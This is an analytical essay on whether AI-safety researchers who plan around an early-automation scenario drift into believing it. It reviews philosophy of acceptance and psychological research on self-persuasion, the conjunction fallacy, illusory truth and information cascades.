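Paglieri thinks beliefs and goals can explain Bratman's cases without acceptance. The builder believes that the costs probably won't reach the top of the range but could, and she badly wants to avoid financial trouble. Those beliefs and that goal are enough to explain her budget. He finds it odd to say that she "accepts" that costs will soar when she just doesn't want to risk it.

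His objection works well against the simplest version of our researcher. With a credence of 30% and a leverage of three, she can calculate that 56% of her effort should go to the early scenario without having to treat anything she doubts as true. If everyone who plans on short timelines kept doing this calculation, they would have no premise to drift into believing.

But people can't calculate the probabilities for every decision. According to Engel, critics of purely probabilistic accounts of reasoning object that the calculations would be impossibly complicated, and that people generally reason from claims they take as settled. Our researcher does the calculation once and then works from a premise. Any trouble would start after that, when she is no longer considering the probabilities.

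Engel agrees that acceptance differs from ordinary belief, but he thinks Bratman and Cohen make it far too independent of belief. In his view it is a kind of belief, because it rests on what a person already believes. Someone who sees clouds gathering may take it for granted that it will rain and carry an umbrella, but they wouldn't do this if they didn't already think rain fairly likely. Doing so on a sunny day with a dry forecast would be a little irrational. The builder's £18,000 also depends on her opinion of what the work might cost. Engel argues that even the lawyer accepts her client's innocence because she believes he is guilty. If she thought him innocent, she wouldn't need to make an effort to assume it.

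The example of the lawyer seems to me to be Engel's weakest.

It shows that she has some belief about the case, but she believes the opposite of what she accepts, so her acceptance can hardly be a form of believing in his innocence. The other examples support a more modest conclusion, that what people accept should depend on what they believe. Our researcher's plan does depend on her beliefs in this way. If her credence in the early scenario fell from 30% to 5%, the same leverage of three would give that scenario only 14% of her effort, and she should change her plan.

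Drift would reverse this dependence, with the plan changing the credence. Engel doesn't discuss drift, but he describes a state that could look very similar from outside. Cohen thought that a self-deceiver believes one thing and accepts the opposite, and Engel agrees for at least some cases. So a researcher who says "more likely than not" after a year of planning on 2028 may still believe what she always did and be reporting her premise by mistake. If offered a bet, she might go back to 30%. If she bets at 56%, her belief has changed, which leaves the question of why. These philosophers rely mainly on examples, but psychologists have run experiments on whether assuming or arguing for a claim makes people believe it.

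### Comfortable improbabilities

People who work on AI safety have argued about whether anyone can safely plan on something unlikely. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive the arrival of AI smarter than people. He proposed that those working on the problem aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the odds of survival, however slightly, without fooling themselves about those odds.

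Yudkowsky warned in particular against one tempting argument. Someone has a clever scheme that almost certainly won't work, but she reasons that if it can't work, everyone will die anyway, so she may as well assume that it can. Like the leverage argument, this reasoning leads people to plan for the world in which their work would matter. Yudkowsky replied that people don't stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true and assume that it isn't. He called these assumptions comfortable improbabilities.

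If each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that three are all true is about 3%, and for four it is less than 1%. Yudkowsky thought a person could reasonably make at most one such assumption, and that people who reason this way usually don't count how many they have made.

Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he agreed with Yudkowsky about strategy but found talk of dying demotivating and preferred the example of the losing card player. He admitted that this might encourage people to assume comfortable improbabilities, and urged them not to. He distinguished those from things that have to go right if humanity is to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several such things to go right, he wrote, and it is legitimate to work on one even if the others will probably fail.

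Suppose a plan needs both a reliable test for dangerous models and a government willing to require it. An engineer can build the test on the assumption that some government will require it, even if she thinks that unlikely. She still knows the plan's weak point and can say who is working on it. Someone who makes the same assumption because she can't bear to think otherwise has no reason to keep checking it. Ladish's distinction is good in principle, but a person may not know which kind of assumption she is making.

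Several people who commented on Ladish's post doubted that telling people to be careful would be enough. One pointed out that people usually make the bad assumption without stating it, even to themselves. They just never ask whether someone else on earth might find an approach they have missed. Ladish answered that he was more worried about people who had stopped looking for good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing "all your plans will fail" so often had hurt their motivation. He also said he didn't know how many other people his framing would suit.

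MIRI returned to the warning in a 2024 strategy update, saying that giving up would be a mistake, but so would "mentally living in a more-optimistic (but not real) world". It reasoned that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, and that people who had kept a realistic view of the situation would be better able to use it.

Our researcher is in less danger than the person Yudkowsky describes, as long as she has made only one assumption, knows its probability and still gives 44% of her effort to the other scenarios. But a plan for 2028 rarely depends on just one assumption. She may also be assuming that a careful company will be in the lead, and that it will let outsiders test its models. If she gives each of those an even chance, and they are independent of each other and of the date, the probability that all three assumptions hold is 7.5%, down from 30% for the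 date alone.

Those extra assumptions are optimistic, as are all the ones that Yudkowsky, Ladish and MIRI were arguing about. So if acting on a premise can turn it into a belief, it could make people too optimistic as easily as too alarmed. The same person could even come to expect AI too soon and be too confident that it will go well.

Neither side in this dispute measured anyone's beliefs, and Yudkowsky's claim that people slide from one assumption to the next is based on his own observation. MIRI's history is a small piece of evidence that people can avoid this. MIRI began a new research push in 2017, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the push had largely failed and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They had spent three years acting on the chance that it would work, and they could still conclude that it hadn't.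 But they had three years of results to judge it by, which someone planning on AI's arrival in 2028 won't have until the date is close.

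## Does imagining or arguing for a scenario make people believe it?

People who explain, imagine or argue for a possibility usually come to think it a little more likely, even when somebody else picked it for them. In the best field experiment on arguing, people's estimates moved by a few percentage points. None of these studies tested AI researchers, and participants spent minutes or hours on a task, not years.

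### Assuming something for the length of a task

Derek Koehler reviewed experiments on explaining and imagining in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. In an experiment of this kind, a psychologist might ask someone to explain how a team could win its next match, and then ask how likely a win is.

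Koehler thinks explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely because people temporarily assume it is true. Someone asked to explain why a team will win checks how well a win fits what she knows about the players, and it usually fits fairly well. A defeat might fit just as well, but nobody asked her to explain one, so a win comes to seem more likely to her and the alternatives less likely.

This temporary assumption closely resembles what Bratman and Cohen call acceptance. Koehler concludes that any task that requires people to treat a claim as true makes them more confident in it. If he is right, even the builder who budgets £18,000 should come to expect somewhat higher costs.

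He argues that the assumption changes how people frame a problem, how they judge evidence and what information they look for. All three changes could happen to our researcher. She might start asking what will happen in 2028 instead of whether automation will come by then. If she reads that an AI company is hiring hundreds of engineers, she might take it as a sign of a final sprint, though the company might be hiring because its AI can't do the work. And she might look for things her scenario predicts, such as faster progress on coding, more often than for evidence against it.

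Picturing a scenario vividly may add to this. The philosopher Rivadulla-Duró argues in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* that mental images incline people towards belief, somewhat as seeing does. If so, the concrete "near mode" thinking that Greenblatt favours could also make an early date seem more likely than it is.

Tešić and Hahn also describe the effect of explaining as a consistent finding, but they rely partly on Koehler's review. His broadest conclusion goes beyond his evidence. He reviewed studies of people who explained or imagined things, and inferred that any other task that involves assuming a hypothesis is true would have the same effect. That is a reasonable guess about someone who has planned on a premise for two years, but we can't infer from it how much her confidence in the premise would change.

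### Debaters who don't choose their side

Organisers of international debating tournaments randomly assign debaters to argue for or against each motion. Debaters can't pick the side they already agree with, so the tournaments are a good place to test whether arguing changes beliefs. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four of these tournaments.

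In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered some questions just before the debate. One motion expressed regret that the EU had introduced freedom of movement. The debaters were asked how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. A high estimate would have suited the side arguing for the motion. Debaters could win money for accurate answers, so giving a convenient answer they didn't believe would have hurt their chances.

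Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. They also differed by 5.9 points on how likely the side supporting the motion was to win most of the debates in the other rooms. These gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. By comparison, the debaters' own politics made a 4.6-point difference to their factual beliefs.

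The 7.2 points are the gap between two groups that had moved in opposite directions. Tournament judges, who had no side to argue, gave answers between the two, and Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides had moved about equally, so each had shifted by around 3.6 points. A shift of that size would take our researcher from 30% to about 34%, far short of the slide to 56%.

Averaged over its three measures, the debating study found an effect about a fifth the size of the typical laboratory effect. The third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, barely changed before the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have chosen topics on which people persuade themselves easily, and that journals may prefer striking results. The effect also varied a lot between debating motions, and was more than three times the average on a motion about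 using private military companies against terrorism.

The debaters know that their side was assigned by chance, so being told to argue for a motion gives them no reason to believe it, just as our researcher's leverage calculation gives her no reason to expect automation before 2029. Their beliefs still moved toward the side they were given. A community can also be aware of this bias and still have it. The judges, who know debating well, predicted the shift. At the two online tournaments, they expected a gap of 10.5 points on the factual questions, and the actual gap was 7.8.

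Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't clearly help either. The gap on factual questions fell from 7.2 points to 5.1 after the debate, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The debaters had been listening, since they could list more arguments for the other side than before. When debaters at the online tournaments answered factual questions again on the second day, about 80% of the post-debate effect remained.

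Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, with a gap of about 4 points among those with more than the median years of debating, compared with 10 among the rest. But they were just as biased about which side would win in the other rooms, so a good record doesn't guarantee that a researcher is immune.

One-sided preparation seems to be part of the explanation. Before the debate, 57% of the arguments the online debaters could think of were for their own side. People who spend 15 minutes looking for arguments for one side will find more for that side, and these debaters apparently didn't allow for that when they judged the facts. Our researcher runs the same risk when she reads every report on automated AI research.

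The order in which people learn things may matter too. Schwardmann and colleagues list a 1995 experiment by Babcock and others in which 94 people took part in a mock trial. Those who knew their side before reading the evidence disagreed more about a fair settlement than those who found out afterwards. A later replication found an effect about half as big. Our researcher is now in the same position as the first group whenever she reads evidence, because she already knows which scenario her plans depend on.

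### Why a detailed story seems more likely

People usually plan around a detailed story rather than a bare claim such as "companies will automate AI research before 2029". The story might include which company gets there first, how its rivals respond and what the government does. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, because that detail has to happen too. But added detail often makes the story seem more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

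*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

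The same happened when 245 students estimated the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. Those asked about the flood alone put it at 2.2%, while those asked about a flood caused by an earthquake in California put it at 3.1%.

A more charitable reading is that the mention of Poland gave the second group a useful idea. The two groups of analysts never saw each other's question, so the first group may not have thought of the most likely reason for a break in relations. If so, their 0.14% was too low and the story helped the second group. A third comparison fits this reading. Analysts gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same drop with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that this gap was smaller because people already think of high prices when they imagine a drop in consumption.

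But people also make the mistake when they can see both possibilities at once. In another experiment, 115 students read about a man picked at random from a health survey. They had to say whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. Only 29% of a new group made the equivalent mistake when asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, so the link between age and heart attacks caused much of the error.

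Tversky and Kahneman think people are influenced by the answer to an easier question, which is how likely a heart attack is if the man is over 55. When our researcher plans, she constantly answers questions like that, working out what would follow if companies automated their research in 2028. Many of her answers really are likely, given that premise. If she isn't careful, her confidence in them will make her somewhat more confident in the premise itself.

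Both readings apply to someone who finishes *AI 2027* and now thinks early AI is more likely. If she learned of a route to it that she hadn't considered, she is right to update. But if she thinks that particular story is more likely than early AI in general, she has made the students' mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is possible, but can be very misleading as the main way to estimate a probability. One problem is that scenarios make an outcome seem more likely if it follows from a series of likely steps than if it could come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose ten different things, such as a war over Taiwan or a long shortage of electricity, could each delay automated AI research past 2029. If each has a 10% chance of happening and they are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen.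 Someone who imagines, step by step, how AI research could be automated without such a delay may find every step convincing and never consider the combined chance of a delay.

The Istanbul result suggests that expertise may not prevent the mistake, since many of those analysts used scenarios in their work. But Tversky and Kahneman found that people make it much less often when they estimate how many men out of 100 fit a description, rather than the probability that one man does.

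These experiments test how people judge a story when they first encounter it, so they don't show that acting on a story changes anyone's mind. They are still relevant to drift because plans grow more detailed over time. After a year, our researcher's scenario includes company names, dates and a budget, and those details alone may make it seem more likely to her.

### Cognitive dissonance

Drift looks like a clear case of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. Someone who turned down a degree because of a scenario she thinks unlikely could relieve that discomfort by deciding that the scenario is likely. Many psychologists have thought that this happens mainly to people who acted freely, because people who were following orders have an excuse for what they did.

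In the standard test, researchers have students write an essay against their own opinion, remind some of them that they are free to refuse, and check whether those students change their minds more. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed the answers of 3,822. In nearly every laboratory, the essay argued for raising tuition fees at the students' own university.

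| What the students wrote | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for it, after a reminder that they could refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for it, on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions on other topics, after the same reminder | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Being free to refuse made no difference, but arguing for the policy made students more favourable to it. The effect was about 0.26 of a standard deviation in their final answers and 0.31 in how much their answers had changed. Students who wrote about other topics also became a little more favourable, so only about half of the one-point rise came from arguing for the policy.

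Earlier experiments had found much larger effects. The one Vaidis and colleagues used as their model reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten students in each group. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues looked at 104 earlier studies of this type in their reply to critics, *When Replication Fails* (2024). The median study had 13.5 people per group, and none had its analysis registered in advance. Results from studies this small vary widely by chance, and if the weak results go unpublished, the published ones will exaggerate the effect.

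The critics' best point is that the students who were simply told to write still felt fairly free to refuse, rating their freedom at 4.4 out of 9, so both groups might have felt dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues answer that nine earlier studies, whose authors counted the results as support for the theory, reported even higher ratings in the equivalent group. They agree that one failed test doesn't disprove cognitive dissonance in general.

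This weakens one account of why our researcher might drift, but the worry remains. If the classic account were right, she should drift more than a colleague whose boss assigned the project, because she chose hers. The replication didn't support this. It does support the simpler idea that people persuade themselves by coming up with arguments, which would affect both of them. Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule this out as the explanation. They also found that students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable than the others. But among those who had been reminded that they could refuse, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, which doesn't fit well with the view that people change their minds to relieve discomfort.

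This experiment is limited evidence either way, for two reasons. First, the students gave up almost nothing by writing for five minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who has given up two years of income or a career. Second, the students said whether their university should raise fees, not how likely it was to do so. A researcher could come to like a scenario, or the work it calls for, without thinking it any more probable. The debating study is a better guide to credences because its participants estimated probabilities and were paid for accuracy.

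### Imagining the alternatives as well

If people become too confident because they have explained only one outcome, explaining others should help. When psychologists have tested versions of this idea, people asked to explain several outcomes, or to judge each possible answer on its own, have tended to be less overconfident than people who focus on one. Schwardmann and colleagues also cite work in which people told to think about the opposing side argued in a more balanced way.

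That seems consistent with their own finding that an hour of opposing arguments didn't bring the debaters together, because the debaters heard the other side's case from opponents they were trying to beat. They didn't have to assume that it was true and work out how it could be. Koehler's account suggests that this exercise is what matters, so our researcher would get little protection from merely reading the sceptics.

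She might get more from the 44% of her effort that goes to later scenarios, provided she imagines them as concretely as the early one. A month-by-month plan for 2028 with a single line added, "or it takes longer", doesn't meet that condition. A researcher who puts all her effort into the early scenario has no work on later ones to balance it, even if the leverage argument justifies her choice.

### From fifteen minutes to several years

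Together, the experiments make a small drift in our researcher's credence fairly likely, but they provide much less evidence about a large one. Knowing that the premise is a device probably won't protect her completely, since it didn't protect the debaters. Experience may reduce the effect without ending it.

We can't calculate the effect of two years by multiplying the effect of 15 minutes, because the shift might stop growing after the first week, once our researcher has thought of all the obvious arguments. The debates can't show whether it does, because debaters argue a new motion every round and often switch between supporting and opposing. One result does suggest that repetition matters. After the debates, in which many people had argued against their own political leanings, political differences in their factual beliefs shrank, while the differences created by the assigned sides largely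 persisted. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people keep having to argue for their side. Our researcher argues for hers in every grant application. She also hears it from colleagues, which could strengthen her belief through the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after encountering it before.

Unlike most people in these experiments, she also gets real news about her question for years, which could make the drift worse or correct it. Suppose that over a year she reads ten neutral reports, each as likely in a world heading for early automation as in any other. Because she is thinking in terms of her scenario, she treats each one as 10% more likely in the early-automation world. Together, these errors would multiply her odds by about 2.6 and raise her credence from 30% to 53%, even though none of the reports was evidence for early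 automation.

One strong piece of evidence against the scenario could undo the whole increase. If she then learned something three times as likely if the scenario were false, and weighed it properly, her estimate would fall back to 27%. Where strong evidence arrives often and points both ways, a small bias in reading the weak evidence wouldn't matter much. But over the 18 months that Todd reviewed, the strong evidence mostly moved people towards earlier dates, so it would have done little to correct a researcher who was already drifting that way.

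## Does hearing a scenario repeated make it seem more likely?

Our researcher argues for her scenario every few weeks, but she hears about it every day. That repetition alone may make the scenario seem a little more likely to her, because of the illusory truth effect. People find a statement slightly truer after encountering it once, and each further encounter adds less. Nobody seems to have tested the effect on forecasts about AI, so applying it to her is partly guesswork.

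### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, people read a list of plausible but obscure statements, such as that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days, and rate how interesting each one is. Later that day or a week later, they rate how true each statement is on a list that mixes the old statements with new ones. Careful versions vary which statements are repeated from one participant to another, so that the repeated statements aren't just more believable to begin with. On average, people still rate the repeated statements as truer, whether the statements are true or false.

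*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) discusses two explanations for why repeated statements seem truer. The older one is that a statement is easier to take in the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The newer one is that reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between its ideas, and people judge a statement truer when its ideas seem to belong together. Someone who has read "automated research" and "2028" in the same sentence a hundred times may feel that they go together. Both could be right, since stronger links may make a repeated statement easier to take in.

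Trusting familiar claims can be reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people often choose reliable friends and newspapers, so a claim they have come across before may well be more likely to be true than a new one. But the habit misleads our researcher when she keeps hearing "2028" only because her team agreed to plan on it, though she may fairly learn something from the team's choice of that year.

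### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues combined 366 results from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), meaning that repeated statements were rated 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones on average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

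Repetition may raise truth ratings only slightly. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, showed 296 American adults false trivia and conspiracy theories that other people had found about equally plausible. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), repetition raised the average rating from 2.80 to 2.95 for the trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for the conspiracy theories. On average, participants still rated both kinds as more false than true.

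The published record probably exaggerates the effect. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, found that 96% of the studies that reported an overall test had a positive result. Even if the effect is real, studies with so few participants should have missed it more often. Ye and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as would happen if weak results often went unpublished. Their estimate of 0.37 allows for this, but the correction works less well when studies differ as much as these do. They also had to fill in missing standard deviations for 136 of the 366 results, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.44.

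The effect is very likely real, since Bowes and Fazio also found it in an experiment whose hypotheses and main analysis they had fixed in advance. Its size is less certain.

### Hearing it many times

Our researcher has heard her scenario hundreds of times, but the 0.37 figure is for one earlier exposure, because Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed people a statement several times before the test.

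Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested more repetitions. In their second experiment, 57 people spent about an hour rating how interesting they found trivia statements, each shown 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated how true these and some new statements were, on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, compared with 4.26 for statements seen once, 4.78 for those seen nine times and 4.87 for those seen 27 times. The first exposure added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. An experiment with up to nine repetitions showed a similar pattern.

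If hearing a scenario at work follows the same curve, most of the effect will come early. A new recruit's belief in the scenario might grow more in her first month than our researcher's does in her third year. But Hassan and Barber put all their repetitions in one session, and they suspect that repetitions spread out over time have more effect. They also had too few participants to show whether ratings keep rising after the ninth exposure.

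People at work rarely repeat each other word for word, but rephrasing a claim doesn't seem to weaken the effect. Across the 16 results that Ye and colleagues found for paraphrased statements, the effect averaged 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition, a difference they couldn't distinguish from chance. The effect was still present, averaging 0.25, when people rated statements more than a week after first seeing them. But very few studies have waited longer than a month, so we don't know what happens over years.

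Repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, which stated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. The repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. A minister who hears "2028" over and over from the same campaigner may react the same way. Our researcher has less reason to be suspicious, because her colleagues are using the date to plan their work, not to convince her of anything.

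### From trivia to forecasts

People who rate trivia usually have nothing but repetition to judge by, whereas our researcher has arguments, data and a probability she once worked out. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, 2026) cites evidence that people rely on repetition most when they lack relevant knowledge or can't easily recall it. Her knowledge should therefore protect her somewhat, at least when she stops to go through her reasons.

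Expertise in AI probably won't protect someone completely from this effect. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people who accept climate science still found sceptical claims about it more believable after repetition. And unlike a zoologist asked how long giraffes are pregnant, an AI expert asked when companies will automate their research doesn't know the answer.

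How likely the scenario seemed to begin with may matter more than repetition. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, showed 232 people absurd statements, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs, five times each. On a scale from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), the repeated statements averaged −41.2 and equally absurd new ones averaged −43.6. Repetition therefore raised the average rating by 2.4 points, but people still firmly rejected the statements. Only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements higher than the new ones, and 28% rated them lower.

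The closest evidence on predictions comes from Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*. They had people repeatedly imagine events that might happen in their own lives. All the events became more detailed and easier to picture, but people came to think an event more likely only if they had been unsure about it at first, not if they already expected it or found it implausible.

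A credence of 30% is in the uncertain range, so repetition may sway our researcher more than it would sway someone who gives early automation a 1% chance and works on it anyway. Soter's account of acceptance suggested the opposite, that people who plan on the least likely scenarios would be the most tempted to change their beliefs. Both could be true, because the strain of acting against a belief and the familiarity of a claim are separate influences.

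Repetition could plausibly add a few percentage points to our researcher's estimate, but it is hard to say how many. In Bowes and Fazio's experiment and the two by Hassan and Barber, one earlier exposure raised truth ratings of trivia by about 3–12% of the scale's length. If truth ratings worked like probabilities, that would take her from 30% to between 33% and 42%. But someone can rate a statement 4 out of 6 without having any probability in mind, and our researcher can look up her old calculation.

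Repetition might make her more confident in her estimate without changing it. Stump and colleagues describe evidence that repetition makes people surer of their judgments as well as more likely to call a statement true. She could keep saying 30% and gradually forget that it was a rough guess.

The effect also seems to depend on contrast. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* notes that it appears reliably only when people encounter repeated and new statements together. Our researcher makes a similar comparison when she weighs 2028, which she hears about daily, against 2040, which hardly anyone at work mentions. If a team discussed both dates equally often, repetition would give neither an advantage.

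### Calling it a planning assumption

What people do when they first meet a statement makes a large difference to whether repetition affects them later. These are Ye and colleagues' averages:

| When people first met the statement | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| They judged whether it was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| They did something unrelated, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
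| They just read or heard it | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
| Nothing indicated whether it was true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Something indicated that it was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |

Repetition had little or no effect on people who judged whether a statement was true when they first saw it. People who had a sign that the statement was false later rated it as less true than new statements. These averages come from different sets of studies, which also differed in other ways. But when Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences, the result for judging truth held up, as did the contrast between having a sign that a statement was false and having no sign.

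A planning meeting is more like the unrelated task, because when someone says "Suppose companies automate research before 2029", people discuss what to do about it, not whether it will happen. Phrasing the premise as a question might help, since Ye and colleagues mention that repetition didn't reliably make headlines more believable when they were phrased as questions. "Will companies automate research before 2029?" leaves the matter open, but "Who will check the models in 2028?" assumes the answer is yes, and *Illusory implications* argues that meeting an idea in passing can also change what people believe about the claims it implies.

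Calling the scenario a planning assumption might keep repetition from making it seem more likely. The nearest test, Riesthuis and Woods's *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023), included opinions such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". When people first sorted statements into facts and opinions, repeating the opinions didn't make them seem truer. When a different group sorted the same statements by topic, repetition raised the opinions' truth ratings by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. They didn't assign people to the two experiments at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of this result. Still, it suggests that noticing what kind of claim you are hearing gives some protection against the effect of repetition.

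That protection may not last. *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* describes four studies in which people read statements with qualifiers such as "improbable" or "impossible" attached. Two days later, they rated those statements as more likely to be true than new ones. People may remember a claim for longer than they remember the doubt that came with it. The evidence conflicts, because doubtful qualifiers weakened the effect of repetition on average in the few results of this kind that Ye and colleagues collected. But they also report that the benefit of judging a statement's truth at the start seems to wear off after about two days.

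If these findings carry over to forecasts, calling a scenario a "planning assumption" should help most the first time someone hears it, though none of these experiments tested that label. But the label doesn't give the scenario's probability or prompt listeners to think about it. "We're planning on automation before 2029, which we think is 30% likely" does both, and a new colleague who disagrees with the 30% will have judged the claim before hearing it again.

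General warnings are less promising. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, telling people that some of the statements might be false made no clear difference, whether they were told before first reading the statements or just before rating them. So a note at the front of a strategy document saying that some of its assumptions may be wrong would probably do less than a probability next to each assumption.

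## How can a group mistake its members' plans for evidence?

Three people on our researcher's team are preparing for automated AI research before 2029. They may all have chosen this work because it would matter most if automation came early. But even if no one says "2028", a newcomer may suppose that well-informed people wouldn't do this work unless they thought early automation was likely. She would then be mistaking their plans for evidence. If she starts to speak more confidently about early automation, they may take her confidence as evidence, even though it came from their own plans.

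### What a job reveals about a belief

Suppose someone can take only one of two jobs, preparing either for early automation (S) or for anything later (not S). If p is her credence in S and L is her leverage in each scenario, she should take the early job when

p × L(S) > (1 − p) × L(not S)

If r is L(S) divided by L(not S), this simplifies to p > 1/(1 + r). If her work would count equally in both scenarios, r is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so taking the early job shows that she thinks early automation is more likely than not. If r is 3, the threshold falls to 25%, and if r is 9, it falls to 10%. Our researcher, whose credence is 30% and whose r is 3, should take the early job, and so should a colleague with the same r who is 90% sure of early automation. An onlooker who knows their r can infer only that both credences are above 25%, and one who doesn't know it can't infer even that.

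A change of job doesn't show a change of belief either. Correcting our researcher's leverage with Taylor and MacAskill's figures for the value of the future lowered it to between 1.9 and 2.3. That raises her threshold for taking the early job to between 30% and 34%, so she would narrowly turn it down, even though her credence hasn't changed.

Decision theorists know a general version of this problem. They usually infer a person's probabilities from her bets by assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. If the prize's value to her depends on what happens, which they call state-dependent utility, they can infer only the product of probability and value from her bets. Someone could double the odds he attributes to her, halve the relative value of the prize, and predict the same choices.

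Even the $100 ticket has this weakness. Suppose a dollar would be half as useful to our researcher if companies had automated AI research, perhaps because she would have less time to spend it. She would then pay only about $18 for the ticket, even though her credence is still 30%.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, got around the problem by using more information than a person's actual choices provide. Wakker (1987) explains in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* that their method recovers her probabilities if we also know what she would prefer under some hypothetical set of probabilities. Someone could ask our researcher how she would divide her effort if early automation had a 50% chance. She would say 75 to 25, which implies a leverage of three. Her actual division is 9 to 7, and dividing that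 ratio by three gives odds of 3 to 7, or a probability of 30%.

*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the 1983 method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The paper develops an alternative that does. The 1983 method also requires the newcomer to ask her colleagues how they would act, because she can't watch them act on odds they don't hold.

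### How people come to copy one another

Colleagues' choices can also mislead the newcomer when everyone wants the same thing and reasons well. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices regardless of their own information, so later choices add no new evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how easily this can start.

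In a simple model, people decide one after another whether to work on early automation. Leverage is equal, everyone starts at even odds, and each person has a private hint that is right two times out of three. They can see what the people before them chose, but not why.

- The first person has nothing else to go on, so she follows her hint.
- The second can tell from her choice what her hint was. If his agrees, he does the same as her. If it doesn't, the two hints cancel out and he flips a coin.
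- If both chose early automation, the third joins them whatever her own hint. Their choices together are worth 2.5 to 1 (not 4 to 1, because the second person may have flipped a coin). A contrary hint halves that to 1.25 to 1, which still favours joining.
- The fourth knows that the third would have joined anyway, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the position she was in, and he joins too, as does everyone after him.

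After a thousand people have joined, their choices still give odds of only 2.5 to 1 in favor of early automation, a probability of 71%. The group will eventually settle on the wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 33% for someone who ignored everyone else and followed her own hint. Seeing one another's choices has helped the members very little, but sharing their hints would almost certainly have led them to the right answer.

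Cascades also start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even if the hints are barely better than a coin toss, ten people have less than a 0.1% chance of choosing without starting one. Having the best-informed person go first doesn't prevent this. If her hint is slightly more reliable than the others', the second person defers to her, and everyone's choice depends on that one hint.

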